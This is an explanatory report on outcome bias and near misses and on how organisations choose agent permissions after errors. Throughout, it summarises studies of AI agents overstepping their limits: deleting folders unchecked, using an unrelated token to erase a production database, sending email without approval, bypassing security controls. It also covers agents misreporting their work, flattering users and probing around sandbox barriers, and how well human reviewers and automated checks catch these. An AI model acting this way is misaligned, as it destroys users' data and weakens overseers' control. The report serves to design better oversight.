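Evidence from real hurricanes is more mixed than evidence from written scenarios. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of residents of South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 and the storm went elsewhere. Dow and Cutter expected that people might ignore the next warning, but the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. An unnecessary evacuation isn't quite the same as staying in danger and escaping unharmed, but the study is a reason not to assume that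 an effect from a controlled experiment will dominate a real decision.

### Felt risk and calculated risk

People who know the odds can still take more risk after a near miss that barely changes them. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, from calculated risk, which is the statistical chance of harm. They propose that felt risk comes from associations, while calculated risk comes from applying rules to numbers. For example, someone whose house survived the last storm may picture an intact house when they think of storms. Participants in their studies felt safer after a near miss without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

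An employee at the storage company might therefore know what share of the folders contain files and still feel comfortable letting the agent delete another one. Asking employees what they would pay for a backup, or whether they would let the agent work on their own folder, would be more informative than asking them for probabilities, which would not reveal the problem.

The exact mechanism is less settled. Dillon thinks that near misses change how people perceive an event's consequences, rather than its likelihood. In the 2015 experiments, people who read about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general but no more willing to take risks in general, and their optimism statistically accounted for their weaker precautions. Feeling safer, imagining milder consequences and being more optimistic could be three measures of one reaction, or separate reactions that tend to occur together.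 Each account implies that repeating the correct statistics is unlikely to be enough. The people who bought less flood insurance had also received information suggesting that their risk was high.

### Hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a situation had ended and asked what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who really didn't know.

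Hindsight bias distorts people's estimate of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias can distort their judgment of the decision even when the probability is fixed. Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling every participant that the operation killed 8% of patients. In real life, both biases can occur together. After a patient dies, a colleague may believe that the death was predictable and also think less of the surgeon whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

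Blank and colleagues looked for both effects about two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics. They asked 282 people in Britain and Germany how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable the result was, and how good the decision to choose London was. For each extra point people gave the Games for success on a four-point scale, they rated the decision higher by an average of 0.60 points in Britain and 0.57 in Germany. Foreseeability had a smaller separate association with the decision rating, of 0.15 in Britain and 0.23 in Germany, and it explained almost none of the link between success and the decision rating. These are correlations, since the researchers could not change how the Games had turned out, and they expect the relationship to differ from case to case.

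At the storage company, someone with hindsight bias would say "everyone knew there was nothing in those old folders." Someone with outcome bias would say "it worked out, so giving the agent that permission was reasonable." A record of what the company believed before the deletion would counter the first claim by showing that nobody had checked, but it might not counter the second, because people can know the original odds and still let the result sway them.

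### Overreaction and algorithm aversion

Judging events by their outcomes also leads people to overreact when an event is frightening or ends badly. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people handle risk, estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because travelers avoided flying and drove instead, which was more dangerous.

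People may be especially unforgiving of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, then bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the model make its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

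Later work narrowed this finding. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. So people don't have a fixed dislike of algorithms, but they may trust one readily at first and then withdraw that trust too sharply after an error.

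People forgive a near miss but punish an algorithm for a small forecasting error, probably because of what they notice. A forecast that misses by ten points is visibly wrong whatever follows from it, while a mission that survives by luck looks like a success. When an agent deletes an empty folder by mistake, the error is visible but the result is harmless, so these experiments don't predict a single response. An employee who sees a log entry reading "wrong folder deleted" may want to switch the agent off, while one who hears only that no data was lost may soon forget the incident.

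Switching the agent off is an improvement only if the alternative is safer. Suppose the agent deletes a wrong folder once in 500 tasks, and employees doing the same work by hand do so once in 300. If their mistakes are equally harmful, returning the work to employees would increase expected losses by two thirds. A company that has just watched its agent fail has a vivid example of the agent's error, but often no data on how frequently employees make the same one.

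### When a calmer response is reasonable

People who relax after a near miss are not always biased. Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to show when an outcome is informative. A person who doesn't know how many red cards a deck contains can learn about it by drawing one, but a person who knows it is an ordinary deck, and returns each card before drawing again, learns nothing from any draw.

Likewise, the empty folder justifies some relief only while the storage company is unsure how often a wrong deletion destroys something. If it already has records of 100 wrong deletions, one more harmless deletion is not enough evidence for an employee to become half as worried.

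People in the experiments may have had better reasons for their judgments than the researchers recognized. Baron and Hershey concede that participants might not believe the information they receive. Someone who reads that a hurricane is dangerous, but that earlier ones did no damage, may suspect that the official warning is exaggerated. Dillon and Tinsley considered Bayesian updating as an alternative explanation, but found that people felt less at risk even when they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. Learning therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it in the real world, where people learn things about their own houses that forecasts don't include.

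Some near misses are false alarms. AIHA compares precautions against harm that never arrives to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away. If there are no elephants, it makes sense to stop. Announcing a near miss each time an agent deletes a disposable file may teach employees to ignore the announcements. A calmer response is reasonable when the protection is dependable, such as when the deleted file was in a folder that only ever holds copies.

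### Correctives

Warning people about outcome bias is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Baron and Hershey questioned eight participants after their first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet each had rated the successes higher on average. The 44 people in the replication who rejected the use of outcomes are further evidence that intending to ignore outcomes is not enough to prevent the bias.

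A stronger remedy is to have someone judge the agent's conduct before learning what it led to. One employee could write up the task, the agent's instructions, what it checked and what it did, leaving out whether the folder held anything. A second employee would then rate the error and recommend a change in permissions. This prevents outcome bias as long as the reviewer can't guess the result, but reviewers often can. If the company asks for reviews only after disasters, for example, they will know that one happened. Mixing in near misses and some ordinary successful tasks would make guessing harder.

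There is less reason to think an early judgment will survive once the reviewer learns the result. In the card experiment, 44 of the 111 students changed an answer they had already written down. Their first answer concerned a classmate whose choices they hadn't seen, so this wasn't a direct test of rating a decision in advance. Still, the company would be wise to act on the blind recommendation and depart from it only if the outcome reveals something specific, such as a backup that failed to open.

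When everyone already knows the outcome, a reviewer can rate the same error twice, once as it happened and once with the opposite result. Baron and Hershey's first experiment worked roughly like this, and participants gave identical ratings to 46% of the pairs. For the two versions of the bypass case, the estimated effects were 0.53 and 0.21, compared with 1.10 and 0.77 when Aiyer and colleagues showed each person a single version. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differed in other ways and Aiyer and colleagues caution against comparing effect sizes across the two designs. Many of Baron and Hershey's participants also said they had simply remembered and repeated their earlier rating, though even that would be useful to a company that wants consistent rules.

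According to Aiyer and colleagues, *Overcoming the Outcome Bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that emphasizing what decision makers had intended before asking for an evaluation reduced the bias, especially when several decision makers were involved. Gino and Bazerman are among the paper's authors, and independent replications would make the finding more dependable. An agent's intentions are harder to establish than a person's, so the company could instead use the log's record of what the agent had read and checked before it acted.

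Describing a near miss as harm that almost happened has more direct support, since Tinsley and colleagues tested it in three settings and with people of varying expertise. But the main evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and much of it concerns choices in imagined situations. The technique also makes people more cautious whether or not caution is warranted, so a skilled writer could make deleting a thumbnail image sound like a narrow escape. Including the share of folders that held files helps keep the description accurate.

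Managers can also encourage closer scrutiny of near misses. In three controlled studies, brief, subtle messages that stressed accountability, the importance of a project or the need to avoid risk led business students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically. It is uncertain how long the effect would last in an office where employees see the same message every week.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a different remedy for overreaction to an algorithm's mistakes. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. An employee who can strike folders from an agent's list of proposed deletions might similarly be less inclined to abandon the agent after one error. But a little control seems to reassure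 people about as much as a lot, so the company should measure separately whether employees who review the list catch the folders that shouldn't be deleted.

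## What users of agents change after an error

The experiments on outcome bias mostly concern surgeons, storms and card games, so they are only indirect evidence about what people do after an agent makes a mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, provides more direct evidence by combining online complaints with a survey of frequent users.

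### 163,487 posts and 365 ratings

The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, cases where an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from its user's expectations. An agent can fail in this sense and still get the right result. A language model found 4,367 posts describing at least one failure, with 6,623 instances in all. Judged against human labels, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the real ones.

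The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Errors like the storage agent's were reported less often. Agents acted outside the task in 7.5% of instances and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. These shares reflect what people post about and don't measure how often agents fail.

In July and August 2026, 73 frequent users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers, took the survey. Each read a definition and a short story for five of the 23 types of failure and gave ratings on five-point scales for each type, for a total of 365 sets of ratings. Participants who had experienced that type of failure rated their most recent case, and the others rated how they would react if it happened to them.

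| Experience with the failure | Number of ratings | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
| Found it implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower (not statistically significant) | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. The statistical model adjusts for differences between participants and between types of failure, so the result isn't merely due to some people rating everything harshly or to common failures being mild.

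The survey also shows how poorly people remember agents' errors. Before reading any stories, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. If the storage company asks employees what its agent got wrong last month, it should expect a short and unrepresentative list.

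### Instructions, checks and permissions

Participants also described the changes they had made or would make. Among those who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term change was to the agent's instructions, at 36% of the remedies. They chose permission changes more often when an agent had overstepped its authority, and chose to check its work more often when it had misreported what it did. People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often than people who had experienced one.

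One participant found that an agent had changed more code than the task required. This person discarded all the agent's work, redid the fix by hand, and from then on wrote explicit limits into the instructions and reviewed every change before saving it. The participant still rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The researchers observe that the severity rating doesn't reflect the work of recovering.

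The storage company shouldn't conclude that experienced users have found instructions to work better than permissions. An instruction to look inside folders before deleting them is easy to add and addresses the behavior that can lead to a mistaken deletion, but the program will still let the agent delete a folder it hasn't opened.

The two groups were also reacting to different failures. Of the 17 people who rated agents that give in to a user's mistaken view, 15 had experienced this. Only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and 1 of 14 a leak of private information. Restricting access is an obvious response to a leak, but no permission rule stops an agent from being too agreeable. The experienced group may have favored instructions simply because they suited the failures it had seen. The researchers adjusted the severity ratings for type of failure but report no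 such adjustment for remedies.

### The description-experience gap

The researchers cite the description-experience gap, a finding from research on gambling choices, to explain the difference in severity ratings. People tend to give a rare event more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it by experiencing many outcomes.

People choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn them from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds choose the certain loss, but most who learn them by pressing two buttons and watching the results choose the gamble. Across many experiments with one safe and one risky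 option, choices differ by an average of 18.7 percentage points between the two ways of learning the odds.

Small samples are part of the reason. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Even people with long experience may rely on a few recent episodes.

The gap could affect how users judge the consequences of an agent's failure, although the comparison isn't exact, because the experienced participants were rating the seriousness of a failure they had already met, not choosing between gambles. Suppose one wrong deletion in 20 destroys something valuable. If a user has seen three wrong deletions, there is an 86% chance that all three were harmless, and the user may remember them as a nuisance. Someone who has only read about wrong deletions may think first of the lost data. If this happened in the survey, the experienced users were calm partly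 because their failures had been near misses.

Experience can also make people more cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. They cite a study in which young drivers braked and turned less sharply for at least two months after a severe collision, then became riskier again in the third month. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports a laboratory experiment in which people underweighted rare events less when the events were also extreme. A user whose agent has erased a production database might therefore become more cautious than someone who has only read about such an error.

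### Other explanations for the calm

The survey recruited only current users, so it may have missed the people who reacted most strongly. Suppose 100 people experience a failure, and 80 of them rate its severity at 2 and 20 at 5, for an average of 2.6. If 15 of the 20 give up on agents before the survey, the average among the remaining 85 is 2.2, which makes the failure look milder even though nobody has changed their mind.

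The two groups were also judging different events. Participants with experience rated their latest case, which was not necessarily their worst, while the others rated a story they had just read, chosen by the researchers. In one story, an agent edited files outside its assigned folder, and the user noticed and reversed the changes. In another, an agent departed from its plan and erased a production database. A participant who read the second story could reasonably give a higher rating than someone remembering a skipped test.

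These stories show why the study can't settle how people respond to near misses. The first resembles a near miss that was stopped, and in the second, harm occurred, but the researchers did not compare harmless failures with harmful ones. They counted failures regardless of how the task turned out, which is sensible for studying how agents behave but hides how the outcome affects people's responses.

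Experienced users may also have learned that many errors are easy to reverse. For example, a programmer who has undone an agent's changes several times knows that version control stores earlier copies of the code. The researchers favor a similar explanation, that people judge a failure less severe because they have practical ways of handling it. The higher ratings for ease of noticing are consistent with this explanation.

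Those ratings could also reflect complacency. People can only report failures they notice, so users who missed one may have answered that it had never happened to them. Across the 23 types, participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). If an agent bypasses a security control and its user doesn't notice, the user may still feel experienced and safe.

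Finally, people may keep delegating because the benefits outweigh the errors. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users of chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Even consequential failures did little to change the habits of people who felt that AI made them more capable. One business owner was relying on a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation when the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a false investment figure said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

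These were chatbot users, and again people who had stayed. But they show that people's willingness to delegate to a system is a poor measure of how safe they think it is. An employee at the storage company might expect the agent to delete another wrong folder and still prefer using it to tidying 200 folders by hand.

### Delegation regret

People sometimes object to what an agent did even when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages. In one task, it wrote and sent an email to a professor. On 5-point scales, students rated the task's success at 3.70 on average and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at 4.65. For the other four tasks, the average ratings for wanting it to ask first were between 2.40 and 2.85.

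All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most considered its content adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a person accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorization.

The students had in a sense authorized the email, because the task was to draft and send it. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still thought a person should review it first. Users who ask for an action may therefore not think they have permitted its final step. Employees at the storage company could likewise agree that tidying includes deleting and still expect to see the list of folders first.

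High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. The researchers designed the task of checking which version of an assignment to submit to have the highest stakes, but the desire for approval there was only 2.40. In that task the agent recommended a file that the student could check before acting, whereas the email had already reached someone else and could not be recalled. But the two tasks differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether irreversibility or the presence of a recipient mattered more.

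The objection was unanimous, but the survey invited complaints by asking students after each task for its most confusing or risky aspect. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so its quality may explain some of the lower trust. The students also stated their preferences about approval without experiencing the interruptions that approval requests would cause.

### A companion made read-only

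Users sometimes change an agent's permissions after a real incident. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, agents that they treated as partners or friends and that could use tools. One woman's agent modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She then made the agent read-only.

This was a small harm event, not a near miss, because the connection broke. It is also only one case. Another participant reacted differently when her agent breached her privacy by mentioning her occupation in a forum post. She asked it to delete and revise the post. The agent generally consulted her after that, but she didn't always require it to, and the interview did not establish that any technical control enforced this.

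The read-only limit will hold whatever the agent decides, but an agent that has only agreed to consult its owner can still post without asking her. Feng and colleagues found the same difference between enforced and requested limits in the code of twelve open-source projects.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people actually used Claude Code, whereas surveys and interviews depend on what people say they do. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%.

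Interruptions increased too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, as they gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been finding the setting they had always wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Anyone who quit after losing data in the second week would not be in that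 group.

People who give an agent more autonomy as it improves may be estimating the risk correctly. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

None of this shows how people respond to a particular error. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show whether users who interrupted the agent then tightened its permissions.

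Supervising an agent by interrupting it suits some errors much better than others because, unlike an approval prompt, an interruption comes after the agent has started. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a bad edit and restore the old version. Nobody could have relied on interrupting the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

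### The missing experiment

The studies suggest that people who keep using agents often respond to an error by rewording instructions or checking more, and consider permissions mainly when an agent oversteps its authority. The studies don't show whether these people would have responded differently if the same error had done more damage or none. An experiment could test this by keeping the error the same and varying only the damage.

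The missing experiment could partly follow *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which sets an AI's accuracy in advance for each of three tasks and records whether people rely on its answer or act independently. Each participant would supervise an agent tidying a copy of the company's storage. In three of the four groups, the agent would try to delete a folder without looking inside. For the first group the folder would be empty, for the second a sandbox would block the deletion, and for the third the folder would hold work the participant had completed earlier and expected to be paid for. The fourth group would see no error.

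Everyone would know from the start that 180 of the 200 folders contain files and that the sandbox blocks half of all deletions at random. They would therefore learn nothing new about the risk from the outcome, so if the permissions they chose differed between the three errors, that would be evidence of outcome bias.

Half of each group would supervise the agent directly, and the other half would read the log of someone else's session. This design would compare people who experienced an event with people who read about the same event, which the survey could not do.

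Participants would then prepare the agent for a second round. They could allow deletions, forbid them or require approval for them, and they could also rewrite the instructions, pay for a backup or do the work themselves. Approval prompts would take time from a paid task, so caution would have a downside. The results would include people who stopped using the agent. The second round would contain further errors to help separate learning from complacency, since people who had learned from the first error should catch more of them than people who had merely relaxed.

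If half the participants tightened permissions after a loss and 30% did so after a lucky escape, the experiment would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight groups, the total would be about 720.

Usage records could supplement the experiment. Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time, so it could compare how users change their settings after an agent's deletion is blocked with how they change them after one is completed. The two groups might differ in other ways, but people would have chosen the permissions for their own work.

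## Choosing which permission to change

The storage company has seven options. It could change nothing, reword the agent's instructions (a common response among the users surveyed), narrow the agent's scope or credentials, make deletions reversible, add an approval prompt, add an automated check, or stop the agent from deleting at all. The choice depends largely on what prevented the harm, because that shows which protections the company can count on next time.

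### Seven options

Changing nothing is reasonable if the error was trivial, or if a safeguard stopped it and would reliably stop it again. The company should still record the error.

New instructions are easy to add and can address the mistake directly, for example by telling the agent to list a folder's contents before deleting it. But agents don't always follow instructions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the agent had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the program had dropped the instruction from the agent's working text while condensing a long session, so even a perfectly obedient model could have broken it. A boundary that a user states in conversation with Claude Code can disappear the same way, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*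 recommends a deny rule when a user needs a hard guarantee.

Narrowing an agent's scope works even when the agent misunderstands its task, provided the limit applies to what the agent can affect and not just to which commands it can type. In 77 of the 290 reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools failed because they didn't cover shell commands. A storage token that permits deletion only in the test folder applies however the agent tries to delete files. Companies often put off setting such limits. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for their two main controls on AI. Only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, making it the least-chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio said that organizations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better,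 "but that day rarely comes". A near miss is a good time to narrow the agent's scope, because the company has just learned which access the agent can misuse.

Making an action reversible leaves the agent free to work and reduces the damage from its errors. The storage company could keep deleted folders in a trash area for 30 days. Many agents work without this kind of protection. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved a permanent loss of some or all of the data.

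They also built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without the file system, the agent ran the destructive command in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With it, the agent received a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes, but the original files were intact because the changes still needed the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the file system also reduced interruptions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Some actions can't be undone, however, such as an agent reading a password.

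An approval prompt suits an action that is rare, consequential and easy for a person to judge, like the email to a professor that students wished they had seen before it was sent. An automated check can review far more actions than a person can, without interrupting anyone, but it lets some dangerous ones through.

Removing the ability is the only option that doesn't depend on a person or program recognizing the next error. It makes sense when the agent doesn't need the ability, or while nobody understands what went wrong, as when Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet.

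### Matching the change to what prevented the harm

| What prevented the harm | First change to consider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, and the agent doesn't need the ability | Remove the ability or narrow the credential | It costs little and works whatever the agent intends |
| Luck, and the agent needs the ability, but people could undo its effects | Make the action reversible | The next error will do less damage |
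| Luck, and the agent needs the ability, but nobody can undo its effects | Require approval, or add an automated check if there are too many actions to review | Only stopping the action in advance helps |
| A sandbox or deny rule | Keep the permission, correct the instructions and test other routes to the same result | The barrier worked, but the agent may try to get around it |
| An automated check | Narrow the scope behind it | The check will miss some errors of the same kind |
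| A person whose job was to review the action | Keep the prompt and remove less important ones | The reviewer needs attention to spare |
| A person who happened to notice | Treat it as luck | Nobody may be looking next time |
| A backup | Test the backup and make sure the agent can't delete it | The next recovery depends on it |
| Nothing, because the error was trivial | Change nothing | Any restriction would cost more than the error |

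The storage company's case belongs in one of the first two rows. If the agent only needs to delete test data, a narrower token solves most of the problem. If it has to tidy all of the storage, the company should set up the trash area before it runs the agent again.

Which permission to change also depends on the cause of the error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes, including honest mistakes, where an agent misjudges what its action will affect, and overeager behavior, where it understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Mistaking a folder for test data is an honest mistake, and a person who recognizes the folder could correct it at an approval prompt. The PocketOS agent was overeager when it used a token from an unrelated file. Removing such tokens is a more direct remedy than asking someone to approve each command, since a reviewer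 may not know what a token can do.

### How well people review prompts

The largest experiment on approval prompts suggests that adding one often gives little extra protection, even though it seems like the natural response to a near miss because it keeps a person in charge without taking anything away from the agent.

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance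 stayed about the same.

Having people review the commands that the check allowed would barely have helped. The check let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in a post explaining why the check should replace manual approval. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. A programmer whose own work is at stake might read more carefully. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, while a request to delete "old-test-3" looks harmless even when the folder is full of invoices.

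Anthropic's usage records are consistent with inattention, but they don't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do read when there is something substantial to judge. Of all users, 62% have at some point avoided prompts by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

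This is called approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

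People pay more attention to deletion requests than to most others. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to allow other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. The storage company's employees might therefore do better than the testers, at least while deletion prompts are still unusual.

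Telling employees about the near miss may not make them more careful. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for heavy users both hearing about more incidents and approving more actions without close review, so the survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it gives the company no reason to think that a warning email would improve its reviews.

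Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review.

### Rules written in advance

If people review badly under pressure, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

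One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model's help, although that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

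Most of this can be explained by the rules participants chose. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and asking may have seemed the cautious choice.

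Participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, and then saw a permission prompt for it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The storage company should therefore be wary of treating "ask" as a safe compromise between allowing deletions and forbidding them. If it already knows that the agent should never delete invoices, it should write a deny rule now instead of leaving the decision to whoever is at the keyboard.

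But prompts did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make and read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while the testers had to interpret commands. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were also overreach. Dangerous requests are much rarer in real work, which makes it easier to stop looking for them.

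The difference suggests that better prompts would help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products are a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that a prompt restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to one exact action, show the combined consequence of the agent's steps, and make its claims checkable. Salerno and colleagues would also include whether the action can be undone, and how. The storage agent's prompt might read: "Delete old-test-3? It contains 212 files, last opened yesterday. You can restore it for 30 days." The storage service should supply those facts, since the agent might get them wrong.

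### What each change would save

The company can compare the options by estimating what each would save and cost in a year. Suppose the agent performs 10,000 tasks a year and each harmful deletion costs $20,000. The manager earlier estimated the risk of harm at 0.000244 per task, so the company should expect about 2.4 harmful deletions a year, costing about $48,900.

Now suppose each task involves three actions and the company requires approval for all of them. Employees would answer 30,000 prompts a year. At 10 seconds each and $80 an hour, that would take about 83 hours and cost about $6,700. If employees catch 13.6% of harmful deletions, the prompts would save about $6,600, so the company would roughly break even. An automated check that catches 89% would save about $43,500, before subtracting the cost of the check.

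The result for prompts is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Prompts save | Prompts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $6,600 | $6,700 |
| Employees catch 5%, as the testers did after 50 prompts | $2,400 | $6,700 |
| Employees catch 59.6% and take 7.9 seconds, as in Yan's study | $29,100 | $5,300 |
| Each loss costs $2,000 | $660 | $6,700 |
| The risk is 0.00044 per task, the administrator's estimate | $12,100 | $6,700 |
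| The risk is 0.00066 per task, using the count of full folders | $18,000 | $6,700 |
| Only deletions need approval, 800 a year | $6,600 | $180 |

The last row is the most useful for the company. Earlier, the agent deleted 40 folders in 500 tasks, which comes to 800 in 10,000. All the expected loss in this example comes from deletions, so the other 29,200 prompts cost about $6,500 and prevent none of it. With 800 prompts, employees could spend a minute on each for about $1,100 a year and would probably catch more than 13.6%.

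Anthropic reported that in an earlier evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behavior. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, but even at 30% the check would save about $34,000. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. At that rate, 30,000 actions would produce 120 wrong blocks, which would cost about $800 a year if each took an employee five minutes to sort out.

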